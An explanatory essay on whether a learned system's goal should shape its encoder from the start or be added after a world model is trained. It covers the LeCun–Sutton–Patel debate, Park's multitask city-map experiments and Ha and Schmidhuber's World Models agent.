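# Whether goals shape a learned system's representations from the start or can be added after a world model is trained

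## Two views of when a goal should enter training

A machine that acts, such as a robot arm or a program that plays video games, needs a model of how its surroundings behave and a goal to pursue. Engineers can supply the goal from the start of training, so that it influences what the machine learns about its surroundings. They can also train the machine to predict its surroundings first and add the goal later. Researchers disagree about whether this choice makes a lasting difference. Some expect a system trained without a goal to miss things it will later need to pursue one. Others think that a good general model of the world will serve almost any goal, and that learning it first is more efficient.

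The timing of a goal in training raises three questions: whether it affects what a system learns at first, how quickly a system given the goal later can catch up, and whether any difference lasts. An answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to all three. Suppose two people move to the same town. One starts delivering parcels immediately, and the other explores for three months before taking the same job. By then, the courier probably knows which buildings have a back entrance and where a van can stop, while the explorer knows the river path and the cafés but hasn't noticed the loading bays. It is less clear how long the explorer would need to catch up, perhaps a week since the streets are already familiar, and even less clear whether anyone could tell the two apart a year later.

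### Encoders, world models and rewards

The learned systems discussed here are neural networks, which use a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing at its objective. Each step follows the gradient, the direction of change that lowers the loss fastest. The objective is whatever quantity the engineers chose to optimise, and every trained network has one, even a network that only predicts the next frame of a video. A goal is narrower than an objective because it is something to achieve in the environment, such as collecting a reward, reaching a target state or carrying out an instruction.

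A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers. The encoder, the part of the network that receives observations, might condense them into a few hundred. Those numbers are the representation, and a single vector of them is a latent. If two pictures of a table, one with a key on it and one without, produce the same latent, then no later part of the network that receives only the latent can treat the two scenes differently. Most of the argument about early and late goals concerns details like the key, which the encoder may discard.

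Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn reward, a numerical score for what it has just done. The policy chooses actions, and the value function estimates the total future reward from a given state. Some systems also have a world model, which predicts how the environment will change, usually given the system's next action. A latent world model predicts future latents rather than future images.

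Building a world model requires no reward. Self-supervised learning takes its targets from the data itself. For example, a network can learn to predict a hidden patch of an image or the next second of a video. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) estimate that a self-supervised sample provides roughly millions of bits of information to learn from, a human label 10 to 10,000 bits, and a reward only a few bits for some samples. These figures accompany a drawing of a cake with reinforcement learning as the cherry, and are rough estimates rather than measurements. They also give every bit equal weight, regardless of whether it is useful for any goal.

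In model-first training, engineers train a predictive model without a goal, then add one by planning with the model, attaching a new module or training further. In joint training, a prediction loss and a goal-related loss shape the same encoder at the same time. When engineers add a goal later, they can freeze the encoder, which holds its weights fixed, or fine-tune it, which trains it further on the new objective. Researchers test what information an encoder has kept by training a small model, called a probe, to predict a known variable, such as the key's position, from the representation. They can find out which loss put that information there by stopping a gradient, which prevents one loss from changing a chosen part of the network, and checking what disappears from the representation.

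### LeCun's modular machine

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in detail for learning the world model first in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He noted that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while driving systems go through millions of simulated trials and remain less reliable. He attributed the difference to the teenager's existing world model. Before ever driving, the teenager knows roughly what happens when a heavy object takes a bend too fast. Because real-world trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous, he concluded, a machine should learn what it can by watching and use trials only for the rest. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary from four months earlier, describes a world model that learns largely by passive observation and less often by interaction.

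The proposed machine has six modules. The perception module, which contains the encoder, estimates the current state of the world. The actor proposes a series of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. A short-term memory stores states together with their costs. The cost module reduces a state to a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's discomfort, and the agent acts to keep that number low. The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

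The cost module is where goals come in. It adds two terms:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which covers things like damage, a low battery or, for a legged robot, failing to stand up. Engineers hard-wire it, and LeCun rules out changing it through training in order to stop the machine from drifting into bad behaviour. TC is the trainable critic, which learns to forecast future intrinsic costs. In the simplest version, it retrieves an old state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, and is trained to reduce the squared difference between that cost and its forecast. The critic is close to a value function with the sign reversed, since it estimates future cost rather than future reward.

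The machine acts deliberately by planning. The encoder turns the present observation into a state s[0]. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states s[1], s[2] and so on, and the cost module scores each of them. The actor revises the sequence until the total score is low, carries out the first action or the first few, and begins again from the new observation. Control engineers have long used the same procedure, called model-predictive control, though with hand-written models and costs. The procedure suits goals added after the world model is trained, because a new goal requires a new cost function but, in principle, no change to the encoder or the world model.

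But the cost C is a function of the encoded state s. If the encoder has dropped the information that a key is on the table, no cost function can favour the states in which the machine finds the key. Whether a goal can be added after training therefore depends on what the encoder drops.

LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a model that learns to predict the representation of one part of its input from another part. Let x be a stretch of video and y the stretch that follows. Encoders turn them into s_x and s_y, and a predictor estimates s_y from s_x. An extra variable z stands for whatever x leaves open, for example whether a car approaching a fork will go left or right. The prediction error is the distance

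D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

A network could bring this error to zero by encoding every scene as the same constant. To prevent that, training also pushes s_x and s_y to carry as much information as possible about x and y, and pushes z to carry as little as possible. Balancing these aims leads the encoder to keep what it can predict and discard much of what it cannot, such as LeCun's examples of the texture of a carpet, the ripples on a pond and the leaves moving on a tree.

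Nothing in that compromise refers to a goal, and an unpredictable detail can still be important. Leaves, for example, hardly matter to a driver but are essential to a machine that sweeps them up. Dawid and LeCun come close to stating this problem when they say that the representation should be independent of any task but that decisions require only the relevant details, which depend on the task. LeCun offers a partial remedy in the 2022 proposal, where engineers can attach extra outputs to the JEPA during training to predict variables known to matter for a class of tasks. He also notes that the gradient of the cost can run back through the perception module, for learning as well as for planning. Either measure would let a goal shape the encoder while it is still forming, so the proposal is mostly, but not strictly, model-first.

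In LeCun's design too, the goal changes perception, but mainly at the time of use, when most of the learning is over. Given a task, the configurator primes the perception module to extract what the task needs. LeCun compares this to the way a person's vision adapts when they search a cluttered drawer or look for fruit in a forest. To detect simple patterns quickly, the configurator might change weights in the early layers of the network. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, it could add inputs that redirect the flow of information between the parts. It would treat the world model in much the same way, as a generic model with a small share of its parameters adjusted for each task.

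How the configurator would acquire this skill remains open. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves for later work how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals. It is hard to see how it could learn which features a task requires without practising on tasks, and if it needs that practice, goals enter the learning after all. The document is a position paper, and LeCun expected that such a system would probably take many years to get working.

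### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks a learning system needs a goal from the start, and he calls training without one "starting in the wrong place". He explained his position at length in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who mostly defended large language models against him. Sutton adopts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". A language model learns to predict the next word of human text, but Sutton does not count this as a goal because predicting words does not change the world. He argues that a system without a goal has no standard of better or worse, so there is no right thing for it to say and nothing for its early knowledge to approximate.

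Sutton's position is that a system learns from all its data, not from reward alone. He said this when Patel asked whether reward carries enough information to teach a newcomer all the tacit knowledge of a job. He described an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component and a transition model, his name for a world model. The value function learns by temporal-difference learning, in which each change in the forecast of future reward is used to adjust the policy. The transition model is "not learned from reward" but from what followed each action. Reward is a small but crucial part of what it has to predict. Sutton defined perception as the construction of the state representation, the agent's sense of where it is now. He did not say what trains perception, or claim that reward has to shape everything a system perceives.

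Sutton's criticism of language models also applies poorly to a system like LeCun's. Part of his criticism is that imitating text has no ground truth, but he grants in the same answer that a model of the world does have one, because you can predict what will happen and then see what happens. A JEPA that learns from video can check its predictions this way without having a goal. The check gives it no reason to prefer one outcome to another, so LeCun's design relies on the cost module for that.

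Both designs contain perception, a predictive model, a component that chooses actions and one that forecasts how well things will go. Their motives also overlap, since LeCun lists curiosity among the possible intrinsic costs and Sutton would include a reward for increasing the agent's understanding of its environment. They differ in schedule. LeCun wants most of the world model in place before the costly trials begin, while Sutton wants no separate training phase. His agent learns throughout its life from one stream of sensation, action and reward, because the world is too large for anyone to teach the agent beforehand what its own part of the world will require.

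LeCun and Sutton both appeal to infants but draw opposite conclusions. Dawid and LeCun report that babies understand object permanence between the second and the sixth month, begin to grasp gravity around the tenth, and reach rational, goal-directed action only around the twelfth. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun was still arguing from childhood in July 2026, when he told a Paris audience that a small child learns more about the world just by looking around than the largest language model learns from the whole written internet. Sutton sees infants trying things, waving their hands and moving their eyes. The observations are compatible with either account. A newborn gets hungry on its first day, so it never watches the world without goals, and LeCun's own architecture has the intrinsic cost in place before any learning starts.

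Sutton made one claim about order itself, when Patel asked him why one could not begin with a language model and add learning from experience afterwards. He replied that nothing makes this bad in principle, but that in practice it has always turned out badly. He speculated that this is because people get locked into methods that rely on human knowledge and then lose to methods that scale better. This lock-in happens to researchers, so the history of the field cannot settle whether an early, goal-free phase also locks in a network's weights.

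### Patel's reply

Patel gave a longer answer after the interview, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He accepts that a language model mostly learns what a human would say next, but argues that this does not matter much. For him, the useful question is whether such a model helps a system start learning from ground truth later, and he thinks it obviously does. Language models with further reinforcement learning have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written whole working applications. The goal-free phase made this possible by supplying a prior, a stock of reasonable first attempts. Reinforcement learning could not have achieved these results from a blank network, which would almost never have produced a correct answer to reinforce.

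Patel's other example is a pair of Go programs from Google DeepMind. AlphaGo started from human games, while AlphaZero started with only the rules. Both surpassed every human player, and AlphaZero was the stronger of the two. Patel concludes that starting with human data did no lasting harm and, at sufficient scale, little good. But the programs also differed in other ways. During the interview, Patel noted that AlphaZero had a different architecture, and Sutton mentioned that it used temporal-difference learning, whereas AlphaGo waited for the final result of each game. Any of these differences could explain why AlphaZero was stronger.

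The Olympiad example is better evidence, but it supports only the view that a goal-free start can make later learning possible where it would otherwise fail. It doesn't show whether the finished system lacks something that an early goal would have given it, since a prior can be very useful and still be incomplete. Patel's essay is more conciliatory than the interview. He expects that if language models reach general intelligence first, their successors will follow Sutton's plan.

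Investors backed both positions in 2026. LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build world models, and the company raised $1.03 billion in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). David Silver, the lead developer of AlphaGo, heads Ineffable Intelligence, a British company focused on reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April, which Fortune (2026) described as Europe's largest seed investment ever.

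### Three claims in one dispute

Someone who says the goal has to come first may be making any of three claims, each of which can be true or false regardless of the others.

- The encoding claim: the objective changes what a network encodes. If engineers train one architecture on the same observations, once for prediction and once for reward, probes will find different variables in the two representations.
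- The repair claim: a goal that arrives later cannot cheaply recover what a goal-free model left out. "Cheaply" needs a yardstick, and the natural one is the data and computation that it would have taken to train with the goal from the beginning.
- The order claim: the same ingredients in a different order end in a different place. Two networks receive the same data, the same objectives and the same amount of training on each, and they still differ at the end because one of them met the goal early.

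Of the three claims, the encoding claim is the easiest to collect evidence for, but that evidence does not establish the repair claim, because two representations can differ without either having lost information. Both encoders may have kept the key on the table, one in a form that a simple probe can read and the other so entangled with the lighting that only a larger probe succeeds. If the key really is missing from the representation, the difficulty of restoring it depends on what the engineers can change. Suppose an encoder f gives f(x₁) = f(x₂) for two scenes that call for different actions. Any policy that reads only the current latent must then respond to both in the same way, and if the encoder is frozen, further training on top of it cannot help. Fine-tuning changes f itself, and because the camera image still shows the key, a modest number of new examples might be enough to restore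 it. Fine-tuning might also damage other things the encoder had learned, a tendency of deep networks that Sutton stressed to Patel. The number of examples needed and the damage done have to be measured case by case.

Testing whether order matters requires comparing networks that receive the same training signals in different orders. If one network learns from reward and another learns only from prediction, any difference between them may be due to the reward itself rather than when it was introduced. Even if a network given a goal late needs extensive retraining, this does not prove that order matters, because it may only be doing training that the other network did earlier.

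The order of training need not affect the final weights. Some losses have a single lowest point, as in ordinary linear regression with enough data. If two training schedules both end with sufficient training on the same loss of this kind, they reach the same weights, wherever they started. Order can have a lasting effect only if the loss has several points where training can settle, or if training stops before it settles. Deep networks usually meet both conditions, so an effect of order is quite possible in them, but this doesn't show how large the effect is, and it could be too small to matter.

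An experiment to isolate the effect of timing would need at least three runs on identical data: one with the goal present throughout, one with a late goal and a frozen encoder, and one with a late goal and an encoder that can still change. With only the first two, a researcher could not separate the effect of adding the goal late from the effect of freezing the encoder. The late runs would also need as much total reward as the early run, or the amount of reward would differ as well as its timing. Systems built for practical use seldom have these controls. A language model receives its goals after pretraining, and a JEPA-based robot planner receives a target after its visual model is fixed, but neither setup includes a matching system trained with the goal from the start.

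## One map learned through seven different tasks

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built an artificial world small enough to allow the controls that practical systems lack. The world consists of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, laid out on a flat map. Park gave each city a random identifier and trained small transformers on geometric questions about the cities. The networks never received a coordinate or a picture of the map. They saw only lines of text like these two:

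```
dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769
cross(c_2345,c_6789;c_0123,c_4567)=TRUE
```

The first line gives the distance between two cities in tenths of a degree, so 769 means 76.9 degrees on the flat map. The second means that the segment joining the first two cities crosses the segment joining the other two. Every network had the same objective of predicting the next character. Park varied only the kinds of question in the text.

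These tasks are goals only in a loose sense. The networks earn no reward, and answering questions is not a goal by Sutton's standard. The setup also differs from the case of an encoder that leaves the key on the table out of its representation of an image. An identifier such as c_0865 contains no information about where the city is, so a network must infer every position from the answers. The experiment can therefore show how tasks shape a map that a network builds, but not how they affect details already present in a camera image.

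### Finding the map and comparing two maps

To obtain a city's representation, Park gave a network the name of a task and the city's identifier, then recorded the activations at the identifier's last digit and at the comma after it. Each position supplies 128 numbers, so the representation has 256. Most of the results come from the fifth of the network's six layers. A linear probe estimates each coordinate as a weighted sum of the 256 numbers. Park fitted the weights on 3,250 cities and tested them on 1,250 others, scoring the estimates by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than guessing the average coordinate every time.

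A probe can find the same coordinates in two networks that otherwise arrange the cities quite differently. To compare the arrangements, Park used centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X be a table with one row per city and one column per activation in the first network, and let Y be the same table for the second. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

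where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator is large when activations in the two networks rise and fall together from city to city, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Put another way, each network implies a similarity for every pair of cities, and CKA measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. Rotating a representation or enlarging it evenly leaves the score unchanged. Stretching it in one direction does not, because the directions in which the cities vary most count most.

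### Seven tasks and seven shapes

Park first trained separate networks on each task. To see the shape of each representation, he used principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the few directions of greatest variation.

| Task | Question | Shape when trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Arcs |
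| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | A two-dimensional surface |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Fragmented clusters |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of several others? | A diffuse cloud |
| Perimeter | How long is the boundary around several cities? | Often a two-dimensional surface |
| Crossing | Do two line segments intersect? | None, because training fails |

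Despite these differences, the coordinates become linearly readable in all six tasks that can be learned alone, with R² approaching 1. Geometry helps explain this. A complete list of distances fixes a flat map except for its position, rotation and reflection, and a linear probe can undo all three. Angles also leave the overall size open, which the probe can correct too. The answers to each of these seemingly narrow tasks therefore contain nearly the whole map, whereas a reward for picking up a key could contain far less information about the rest of the room.

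This is mixed evidence for the encoding claim, since the probes find the same variables in different arrangements. The arrangements differ a good deal, with CKA as low as 0.48 between some single-task networks, and the distance task produces the least typical representation. But some of this variation is chance, because networks trained on the same task can also differ noticeably if they start from different random weights, and Park had only three such runs per task.

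When a model trains on the crossing task alone, its loss stays high, its accuracy stays near chance and the coordinates never become readable. It learns the task when it also trains on any one of the other six. Park suggests that the model builds a map of coordinates from the other task and can then use it for crossing. If so, whether a model can learn one task can depend on whether it also trains on another, much as Patel argued that a language model's prior makes later reinforcement learning possible. But Park trained the paired tasks together rather than one after the other, so the result doesn't show whether crossing could be added to a finished map.

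### Convergence with two tasks

Park next trained networks on pairs and triples of tasks and compared those with no task in common. For instance, one network might have learned distance and triangle area, and the other inside and perimeter. Average CKA rose sharply from one task to two, then levelled off near 0.85 in layers four to six. In layer three it was still rising at three tasks. Among the two-task networks Park compared at layer five, every pairing of different task sets scored above 0.84, while networks with identical tasks and different starting weights scored at least 0.89. Having no task in common therefore reduced similarity only slightly. In a network trained on all seven tasks, a recognisable world map appears in the PCA projection without any probe.

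Every network read 42 million lines in total, so longer training doesn't explain the extra similarity. But Park generated a million lines per task, so a two-task network read two million distinct lines 21 times each, while a single-task network read one million lines 42 times each. A single-task run with two million distinct lines would test whether the number of distinct lines matters. Park's explanation that task diversity produced the alignment seems more likely, because the jump in similarity is so large.

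It is less clear what converged. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, a shorter companion paper, reports that linear maps exist in all the models and that training on several tasks makes them larger until they dominate the principal components. This alone could raise CKA considerably. Suppose two networks each have one direction that encodes the shared map, with a fraction a of the total variance, and one private direction unrelated to anything in the other network. The formula then gives

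CKA = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

The score is 0.5 when a is 0.5 and about 0.84 when a is 0.7. A linear probe would read the map perfectly in both cases. So a moderate increase in the map's prominence could produce a jump like Park's without either network encoding anything new.

High CKA scores also need care because they can include similarity that shuffled data would show. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examined evidence that larger networks have increasingly similar representations. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that the rise in CKA with model size largely disappears after a correction for this similarity, but agreement between networks on each item's nearest neighbours still rises. Park's networks are all the same size, so model size cannot explain the increase he found, but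 his 0.85 is an uncorrected score.

### Why more tasks might lead to one map

The hypothesis under test comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One proposed mechanism is the multitask scaling hypothesis, which holds that fewer representations can serve N tasks than can serve M tasks, where M < N, because each task adds a constraint. If S₁ is the set of representations good enough for task 1 and S₂ the set for task 2, a network that performs both must have a representation in the overlap S₁ ∩ S₂, which cannot be larger than either set.

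That step doesn't explain why networks with different tasks should converge. The overlap for distance and area and the overlap for inside and perimeter could both shrink without moving closer together. Something else has to bring them together, and Huh and colleagues suggest two candidates. All the tasks depend on one underlying reality, and deep networks tend to find simple solutions. The first condition holds exactly in Park's world, since two coordinates per city are enough to answer every question.

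Theoretical work reaches similar conclusions under its own assumptions. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, argue that representations converge because the tasks are diverse, provided that the tasks together cover the whole space of the underlying data. Their guarantee applies to agents that accumulate evidence and solve many classification tasks optimally. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do neural networks learn world models?*, prove that networks biased toward simple functions recover the hidden variables behind the data when trained on multiple tasks, though the result depends on the network's architecture.

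Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 real vision models, those able to solve more tasks had more similar representations. But the models also differed in architecture, training data and objective, so this evidence could not isolate the effect of the number of tasks. Park's experiment tests this effect more cleanly because it keeps the architecture, the world and the amount of training fixed. A single narrow task leaves the shape of the representation largely open, so the shape depends heavily on that task and on the starting weights. Training on several tasks together reduces this dependence. Huh and colleagues expected something similar, and warned that special-purpose systems might never converge because a shortcut could serve their purpose better than a representation of reality.

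They also count some forms of self-supervised learning as multitask training. Filling in randomly hidden patches of images and predicting the next word of varied text both involve solving many small problems. If that is right, the goal-free phase in LeCun's proposal might constrain a representation much as Park's seven tasks do, even though no one chose a goal. Park's results do not show whether this happens, because none of the networks learned about the cities without a task.

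### The map settles early

The representations took shape early in training. In the angle network, the loss first stayed flat while nearby cities gathered into clusters. The map then formed as the loss fell, and the coordinates became slightly more readable just before the answers improved. Park reports that the representation was essentially fixed after about the first 15% of training, though loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising. His PCA projections show this for distance, angle and compass at six points in training, the third at 15%.

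Projections can hide movement in smaller directions, so "essentially fixed" describes only the visible shape. Park relates the pattern to critical learning periods, early phases of training with effects that later training may not undo. But the tasks never changed during these runs, so we can't tell from them how readily the map would move if the training data changed. Park's second set of experiments is relevant here because it adds something new to a finished map.

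### Adding Atlantis

Park invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and tried to add them to the network already trained on all seven tasks, without changing the tasks. In each run he fine-tuned the network on 100,000 questions of one kind that involved Atlantis. He mixed in 20,000 lines from the original training data to limit forgetting, plus 256 lines per task without Atlantis to keep all seven tasks in use. Then he tested whether the network could answer the other kinds of question about the new cities. On his scale, 0 means no improvement over the network before fine-tuning, and 1 means the network handles Atlantis as well as ordinary cities.

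After training on angle questions, the network improved substantially on Atlantis questions of every kind. Training on distance questions taught it to give distances to Atlantis, but it could not use the new cities for any other task. The other tasks fell in between. Those that helped the network use the new cities in other tasks often gained little themselves when it was fine-tuned on a different task, although this pattern was noisy.

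How much one task helped another correlated with the representational similarity (CKA) between networks trained separately on the two tasks. This is odd because the network being fine-tuned had learned all seven tasks together and appeared to have a single shared map. Park calls tasks with low CKA to the others "divergent". Only distance fits this category in practice, since networks trained on crossing alone never learned it.

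He then fine-tuned on all 21 pairs of tasks. He assumed that a pair should do as well on each test as the better of its two members. If perimeter questions alone brought compass performance on Atlantis to 0.6 and distance questions alone brought it to 0.1, the pair should reach 0.6. Pairs that included distance consistently fell short of this. The distance questions made the other task's examples less effective rather than replacing them, since each task in a pair kept its own 100,000 Atlantis questions.

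Probes suggest why. Park fitted a linear probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate the new Atlantis cities. The probe placed them fairly close to their true positions after fine-tuning on angle and compass, but failed completely after fine-tuning on distance and perimeter. Across all the task pairs, errors were nearly ten times larger when distance was included. Park's interpretation, also given in *Divergent Tasks Harm Integration Of New Entities Via Fine-Tuning*, is that training on distance stores the new cities in a separate part of the representation space that the other tasks don't use. He describes the evidence as correlational and leaves the mechanism open. Doubling the network's width, which roughly quadrupled its parameters, did not remove the problem.

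One further run comes closest to testing the effect of timing. Park trained a network with Atlantis present from the beginning, and the probe located its Atlantis cities as accurately as any others. The difference from fine-tuning can't be explained by a shortage of distance questions. With cities drawn uniformly, only about 38,000 of the early network's million distance lines would have involved Atlantis, far fewer than the 100,000 used in fine-tuning. But the early network also saw Atlantis in all seven tasks, and its learning rate was 30 times higher. A fairer comparison would add Atlantis late through all seven tasks. The angle and compass tasks integrated the cities reasonably well, so late arrival alone did not cause the failure, and the task used to add the cities made a large difference.

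The distance task gives different results at the two stages. A network trained on distance alone from the start forms a representation from which a probe can read every city's coordinates. When a finished network is fine-tuned on distance to learn new cities, it doesn't place them on its existing map. The fine-tuning settings, which were delicate, may explain part of the difference. Park found that a larger batch size (more examples per training step) noticeably worsened performance on both old and new cities.

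### A follow-up with numbers and permutations

*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to worlds where two coordinates are not enough to solve every task. One world consists of integers, with tasks such as addition, divisibility and digit sums. The other consists of permutations (reorderings of a list), with 32 properties to predict, such as the number of items left in their original place. Each network learned between one and sixteen tasks, and all trained for the same number of steps.

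Pairs of permutation networks trained on one property each had an average CKA of about 0.14 when the properties were mathematically related and 0.09 otherwise. Networks trained on separate sets of four properties averaged between 0.27 and 0.36. Networks trained on more tasks were again more similar, but their scores stayed far below Park's 0.85. Increasing the number of related properties between the two sets did not consistently raise CKA. The properties of a permutation have less in common than distances and angles on a flat map, which may explain the lower scores. Meng and colleagues also caution that networks trained on more tasks had less practice on each. Some of their networks learned their tasks poorly, whereas Park's single-task networks mostly became accurate.

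They also probed for properties that the networks were never trained to predict. In transformers trained on integers, average R² rose from 0.20 after one task to 0.37 after sixteen. For permutations it rose from 0.21 to 0.30, but an untrained network already scored 0.215, so training on one property had not made the others easier to read. A simpler type of network showed no similar trend on the integer tasks.

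Meng and colleagues fine-tuned transformers on just twenty examples of a task none had seen in training, finding the predecessor of a number, n − 1. A transformer that had already learned eight other tasks, including the successor, n + 1, reached 72% accuracy, while an untrained one scored zero. Without the successor task in the earlier training, accuracy fell to 17%. A transformer trained on sixteen tasks, including the successor, reached only 21%, or 36% with twice as much training. When the new task was sorting, fine-tuning on twenty examples produced no correct answers, even after training on eight tasks. Broad training made a late task easy to learn mainly when it had included something closely related, and adding more tasks did not reliably help.

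## What prediction keeps and what reward keeps: a racing car, counted objects and a jet engine

Park varied only the questions his networks answered. A bigger change is to train one encoder on prediction and another on reward. A calculation with two variables shows how much the two encoders can differ, and when they don't have to.

### A code with room for one number

Suppose an environment has two independent variables, x₁ and x₂, each with mean zero and variance 1. The first changes slowly, like the level of a river, and its correlation with its own value one step later is 0.95. The second takes a new random value at every step, like a dice roll. The reward at each step equals x₂, so it does not depend on x₁.

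An encoder receives both variables and must compress them into one number:

z = a·x₁ + b·x₂, with a² + b² = 1

The condition on a and b keeps the variance of z at 1. Without it, the encoder could reduce its prediction error simply by shrinking z towards zero. Since x₂ is unrelated from one step to the next, the correlation between z and its next value is 0.95a², and the best linear prediction of the next z has a mean squared error of

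1 − (0.95a²)²

The error is 1 when a = 0, which is no better than always guessing the mean. It is 0.77 when z mixes the two variables equally, and lowest, at 0.0975, when a = 1. Training on prediction therefore gives z = x₁, which contains nothing about the reward. An encoder trained to estimate the current reward from z has an error of a², which is lowest when a = 0, so z contains only the dice and nothing about the river.

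Joint training might seem to offer a compromise. If λ is the weight on the reward error, the total loss is

1 − 0.9025a⁴ + λa²

As a function of a², this curve bends downwards, so its lowest point is always at one end. The best code is pure x₁ when λ is below 0.9025 and pure x₂ when λ is above it. When the code has room for only one number, adding the goal early changes nothing until the goal's weight passes a threshold, and then information about the goal replaces everything that prediction had kept.

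The conflict disappears when the encoder can output two numbers. Two uncorrelated weighted sums of x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, together always determine both variables. Their combined prediction error is 1.0975 however the encoder mixes x₁ and x₂, so the prediction objective does not favor dropping the dice. The conflict therefore depends on the capacity of the code as well as on the objective.

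Capacity is harder to judge in a deep network, which can compute more than weighted sums. If the values of x₁ follow a bell curve, an encoder can store x₁ in one number and its square, shifted and rescaled, in the other. These two numbers are uncorrelated, and the second has a prediction error of about 0.19, compared with 1 for x₂. Higher powers of x₁, suitably adjusted, are harder to predict than the square but still easier than x₂. An encoder that only minimises prediction error could therefore fill any number of dimensions with information about the river.

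Something similar seems to happen in practice. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) describes a test on videos of three dots, one stationary and one controlled by an agent's actions. JEPAs with two standard protections against collapse encoded the stationary dot but missed the other two, even though their encoders produced 512 numbers, far more than three positions require. A model trained to infer the agent's action from successive frames encoded the controlled dot but not the stationary one, while a model trained to reconstruct the images encoded both.

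The example also assumes that the variables don't affect each other. Levy (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, points out that an unpredictable feature can be worth keeping if it helps to predict something else. A traffic light's next colour may be hard to foresee, but its present colour helps predict whether the cars will stop. The two-variable example includes such a link if the next x₁ equals 0.6·x₁ + 0.8·x₂ and x₂ is as random as before. A code of x₁ alone then has a prediction error of 0.64, while the best one-number code, about 0.89·x₁ + 0.45·x₂, has an error of 0.36. The best code for prediction now includes part of the reward variable, even though no reward was used to choose it. In controlled experiments, Levy found the same effect in trained encoders, which represented unpredictable features better when those features helped to predict others.

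The things an agent cares about usually have consequences, which makes an encoder trained on prediction more likely to represent them. A key on a table is easy to predict because it stays still, and whether the agent picks it up affects which doors open later. Prediction is most likely to lose a detail that is hard to predict and has little effect on anything else the encoder represents, but a reward can still depend on such a detail.

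### A racing car and the missing road tiles

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early deep-learning agent built by training the world model first. The agent drives a car in a simple video game with randomly generated tracks. The game divides the road into tiles and rewards the agent for visiting as many as possible in the least time. The agent has three parts, called V, M and C.

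V, for vision, is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers, called latents, and its decoder rebuilds the frame from them. Training lowers the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. A second term in the loss keeps the latents close to a bell curve, which limits how much information they can carry.

M, for memory, is a recurrent network, which updates a running summary of the past, made up of 256 numbers, at every step. M uses this summary, the current latent and the agent's action to predict a probability distribution over the next latent. C, the controller, computes steering, acceleration and braking, each as a weighted sum of the 32 latent numbers and the 256 summary numbers, plus a constant. It has only 867 adjustable parameters, compared with about 4.3 million in V and 422,000 in M.

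Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 drives with random actions, then trained V on the frames and M on the resulting latents, using no reward for either. Only C learned from the score. An evolutionary method tested 64 controllers per generation on 16 drives each and used the results to propose the next 64. The finished agent averaged 906 ± 21 over 100 tracks, above the 900 at which the game counts as solved. The best earlier score on the game's public leaderboard was 838, but the two agents differed in too many ways for the comparison to show what the world model contributed.

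A comparison within the experiment is more informative. When the controller could read V's latents but not M's summary, the car wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632 ± 251. Adding a hidden layer to the controller raised the average to 788 ± 141. That controller had 1,443 parameters, more than the 867 in the full agent's controller, so controller size can't explain why the full agent did better. M's summary contained something useful for driving, most likely information about motion, which a single frame lacks.

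Ha and Schmidhuber found that in a second game, based on Doom, V reproduced the brick patterns on the side walls, which are irrelevant to the task. In the racing game, it failed to reproduce the road tiles that earn the reward. They judged this by looking at reconstructed images, and no measurement shows how much the missing tiles affected the score. A likely reason for the failure is that the reconstruction loss counts every pixel equally, so a pattern covering a whole wall affects the loss more than faint markings on a road do. The car still scored 906, presumably because it could steer by the outline of the road.

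In the Doom game, an agent dodges fireballs and earns reward for each step it survives. Ha and Schmidhuber again trained V without a goal, but they also trained M to predict whether the agent would die in the next frame, so M received a training signal about survival and V did not. They trained the controller entirely inside M's simulation of the game and then moved it to the real one, where it survived for an average of 1,092 steps. This was well above the 750 needed to solve the task, although V often got the number of monsters wrong.

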